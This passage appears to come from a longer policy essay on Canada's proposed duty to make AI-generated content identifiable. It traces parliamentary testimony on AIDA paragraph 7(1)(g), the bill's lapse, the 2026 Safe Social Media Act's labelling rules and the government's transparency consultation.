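Other witnesses that day wanted to stop or remake AIDA. According to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 094* (2023), Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group called for its withdrawal and cited a joint letter from 45 organisations and experts. Daniel Konikoff of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association said AIDA needed "fundamental rethinking" if Parliament did not scrap it or separate it from the privacy bill. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet, wanted a separate bill and a full public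 consultation. The three objected to the lack of consultation, the weak protection of rights and a commissioner who would answer to the minister. In their opening statements, none of them mentioned identifying AI output.

Hatfield later said that AI output from other countries would affect Canadians however good Canada's own law was. The duty in paragraph 7(1)(g), for example, probably would not have applied to a picture that someone abroad made with a system never offered in Canada, even if millions of Canadians saw it.

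### After the amendments

At the end of January 2024, Vass Bednar, who ran a master's programme in digital policy at McMaster University, asked for the duty to extend beyond general-purpose systems. In openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #107 for Industry, Science and Technology*, she agreed that people should be able to identify content from those systems, and called this "also critical for the result of any algorithmically generated system". She did not define the phrase, but earlier in her statement she had talked about prices tailored to individual shoppers and search rankings that favour a company's own products.

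The duty would have had a different purpose in those examples, because a personalised price is not a forgery. A shopper who sees one mainly wants to know whether other people are paying less, and would not learn this from a notice that an algorithm set the price. Bednar compared the labels she had in mind to nutrition facts on food, which suggests that she wanted more than a mark of origin. She also hoped to avoid onerous audits, although the amendments would have required an outside assessment of every general-purpose system before launch.

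Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thought the new definitions were an improvement. He warned that AI systems perform poorly when developers train them on the output of earlier systems, and he wanted the act to cover how developers select their data. He did not connect this with paragraph 7(1)(g) in his opening statement, but a developer with a working detector could keep synthetic text and pictures out of its training data.

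At the same meeting, the Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner asked whether the bill adequately protected women against sexual deepfakes. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, said it did not. The detectability duty would have added little protection, because a mark showing that an intimate picture is fake does not stop people from sharing it. Parliament has since dealt with such pictures separately, in the Protecting Victims Act.

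On 5 February Catherine Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, told the committee that she supported the amendment. She said that identifying AI-generated information would help to prevent confusion and a general climate of distrust, and that it was "definitely a good idea to pursue that legislatively" (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 108*, 2024). She also wanted a more independent commissioner and a larger role for human rights in companies' assessments.

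Ignacio Cofone, then at McGill University, asked the committee to expand AIDA's definition of harm, which covered only harm to individuals, to include harm to groups and to democracy. He gave the example of deliberate misinformation that polarises voters. Paragraph 7(1)(g) was almost the only provision suited to political deepfakes, and his change would have made others suitable too.

The Conservative MP Rick Perkins worried that the rules for general-purpose systems went too far, and mentioned a company in his riding that was training a system to tell scallops from surf clams. The detectability duty would almost certainly not have applied to that system, since it has one purpose and does not generate content for the public. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montréal research institute Mila, defended the category because general-purpose systems could be the most dangerous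 if people misused them. He added that stricter rules would encourage developers to build specialised systems. That may be an advantage for most risks, but paragraph 7(1)(g) would not have covered a specialised voice-cloning app, so the same incentive could have led to more unmarked recordings.

Brian Masse, the New Democrat on the committee, said he had met the actors' union ACTRA and that many of its worries about AI belonged under the Copyright Act. Cofone replied that no single statute could deal with all the effects of AI and that copyright law might need its own amendment. At meeting 110, the Liberal MP Ryan Turnbull asked cultural groups about the detectability duty. They welcomed it in part, but mainly wanted developers to disclose their training data. The duty would not achieve this, because a mark showing that an AI system made a song does not show whose recordings the system was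 trained on.

Among developers, Cohere wanted to shift the duty to the businesses that deploy a model.

### Deepfakes and scammers

Bengio gave evidence by video on 5 February, and Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois asked how members could know it was really him. Bengio answered that services such as Zoom and social media platforms should have to state clearly whether video, audio or text came from a computer or a human. His rule would have been stricter than the minister's and would have applied to different companies.

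Bernard Généreux, a Conservative, doubted that the bill would make anyone safer, because a scammer who sends a recorded message will not say that AI made it. This is a good objection to a rule that relies on the sender's honesty, but the detectability duty would have made the provider build in the mark. The scammer would then have had to remove it or find another system, and finding one was not hard. Bengio accepted that criminals could use systems designed elsewhere, and said that Canada would therefore need international treaties. The victim would also have had to suspect something. Garon had mentioned scams in which a cloned voice deceives a grandparent, and few grandparents would run a detector on a call that seemed to come from a grandchild.

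Bengio suggested that cameras and recorders add a cryptographic signature to what they capture, so that people could distinguish genuine recordings from AI-generated content. A scammer can avoid a watermark by choosing a system that does not add one, but cannot easily forge a camera's signature. However, older devices do not sign anything, so a missing signature would prove little for many years, and someone could point a signing camera at a screen that shows a fake. Paragraph 7(1)(g) also could not have required camera makers to add these signatures.

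He still thought the bill would help, because a legal duty to let people distinguish AI content would push companies to find technical solutions. If so, a best-efforts rule is useful even before a reliable method exists. Later events partly support this argument. OpenAI and Microsoft signed Europe's code, which is tied to a binding law, but did not sign Canada's. However, companies do not always wait for legislation. Google introduced SynthID years before the European marking duty took effect.

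Bengio was also sceptical of relying on the Canadian code, the only document that contained the detection commitment at the time. He called it very vague and said that without mandatory rules, responsible companies would be at a disadvantage to those that spent less on safety. Elissa Strome of the research organisation CIFAR considered the code an important first step but thought more had to follow. Masse compared it with a voluntary agreement on car repairs that Tesla had long declined to sign.

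### How the bill ended

Much of the argument over AIDA was about whether to pass it quickly or start again. According to Hatfield, Champagne was telling reporters in November 2023 that the risk lay in doing too little, not too much. Bengio agreed that an imperfect law was better than none. Enforcement would take about two years under the government's approach, so he wanted some provisions to apply immediately, starting with a register of the most capable systems. He did not include the requirement to make AI output identifiable, though the best-efforts part of it might have suited early application, at least for new systems, because it did not depend on regulations.

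Perkins disliked passing an imperfect bill because, he said, Parliament usually takes five to ten years to return to a subject. Clement thought amendments could not make up for the lack of public consultation. Champagne had told the committee that ISED held more than 300 meetings about the bill. Clement counted 223 on the list Champagne later supplied, of which 36 were with American technology giants and nine with Canadian civil society organisations. He wanted the government to redraft AIDA. In case it went ahead with the existing bill, he gave the committee a minimum of eight repairs, none of which concerned identifying AI output.

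The committee moved on to clause-by-clause review in 2024, beginning with the privacy provisions, and never reached AIDA. On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and any government bills that have not become law. The House can agree to revive such a bill in a new session, but an election came first, so members never accepted or rejected paragraph 7(1)(g).

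### Labels on social media

The government introduced its new proposal on 10 June 2026 in Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act (Parliament of Canada, *C-34, 45th Parliament, 1st session*, 2026). Most of the bill is about protecting children and reducing harmful content, but it also contains a duty to label "synthetic content". Under the definition quoted in Sookman's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026), this content must be an audio or visual representation that people are likely to mistake for an authentic recording.

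| | Paragraph 7(1)(g), 2023 | Bill C-34, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of general-purpose AI systems | Operators of regulated social media services |
| Content covered | AI-generated text, images, audio and video | Realistic audio and visual content made by electronic or mechanical means, including AI |
| How people would recognise it | Unaided or with free software | From a label on the service |
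| Maximum penalty for a company | $10 million or 3% of gross global revenue, whichever is greater, on conviction | The same amounts, as an administrative penalty |

The new definition leaves out the cartoon dragon, which nobody would mistake for a recording, but includes a convincing fake made with ordinary editing software. It also leaves out all text, so an AI-written product review, one of the kinds of deception the 2023 duty would have addressed, would need no label.

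It is not yet clear how thorough the labelling would have to be. The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* says services would identify and label certain AI-generated content "to the best of their ability". The government's consultation paper refers to "adequate measures", and Sookman refers to whatever measures the regulations provide for. *Bill C-34 at a glance*, by the law firm Osler, warns that the act's precise scope will remain unknown until the government circulates draft regulations.

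A service would first have to find the synthetic content, and the bill does not require AI developers to mark it. The service would have to rely on marks that developers add voluntarily or under foreign laws, on what users declare when they upload a file, or on statistical detection. The bill also excludes private messaging, so a fake video sent to a family's group chat would need no label even if the same video had one on a public page.

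A separate rule in Bill C-34 would require operators to reduce the risk that a chatbot poses as a human, but only if the system can simulate a sustained human-like relationship. That may leave out many customer-service bots. The consultation paper describes a Toronto man who, in May 2026, negotiated the sale of his car by text message with "Quinn" at a dealership. Quinn offered him $27,162.79. A sales consultant then withdrew the offer, explained that Quinn was an AI chatbot and said the dealership would pay at most $20,000. The dealership honoured the first offer after he went to the media. Section 6 of the amended AIDA would have required the dealership to tell him at once that he was dealing with an AI system, but Bill C-34 might not.

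Sookman, a critic of AIDA, credited the government with avoiding AIDA's approach, but noted that the new bill also leaves most key matters to regulations. An independent Digital Safety Commission, which does not exist yet, would enforce the new bill, whereas AIDA's commissioner would have worked inside ISED. Geist (2026) reported in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that a Conservative MP said the government's own estimates were that appointing the regulator and issuing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more.

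Bill C-34 has reached the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December, one day of public testimony remained, and the committee expected to consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The governing Liberals have a majority, so they can decide which changes pass. The main disputes are over a ban on accounts for children under 16 and the definition of hateful content.

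### The 2026 consultation

Canada has not yet decided what to require of AI developers. The Government of Canada (2026) invited comments on AI transparency from 23 July to 23 September. In its discussion paper, the government asked which kinds of content matter most, whether watermarks, visible labels or metadata would help, and who should be responsible. It committed to working on transparency but not to any new law.

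The paper raises the difficulty of deciding how much AI involvement makes something AI-generated, which the 2023 amendments did not resolve. For example, a phone may process a photograph with AI before saving it, and a journalist may thoroughly rewrite an AI draft. Paragraph 7(1)(g) applied to a system's output but did not specify how much human editing would turn that output into something else. The paper also reports a concern that tools for tracing the origin of content could expose who created or published it. This matters to anyone with a reason to publish anonymously.

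The government now accepts much of what Généreux said about scammers in 2024. It acknowledges that determined bad actors can remove or evade marks, and that catching deliberate deception may require different methods from supporting honest disclosure. The losses it describes come mostly from deliberate deception. An Ottawa couple lost a significant sum in 2023 after a deepfake of a well-known person promoted a fraudulent investment. In a KPMG survey of large Canadian businesses, nearly three-quarters of respondents said AI-powered fraud had cost them between 1% and 5% of their annual profits over the previous year.

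In a 2026 report, a House of Commons committee recommended that the government require clear identification of all "fully synthetic or AI-generated content", using standard labels that the public can see and understand. Narcity's *AI content should be labelled* (2026) reported that the requirement would apply to all relevant sectors, including digital platforms and broadcasters. This would be broader than either of the government's proposals. Paragraph 7(1)(g) could have allowed a free detector instead of labels, and Bill C-34 would require labels only for realistic pictures and sound on social media. The committee's recommendation would still leave the problem of deciding when edited work counts as AI-generated.
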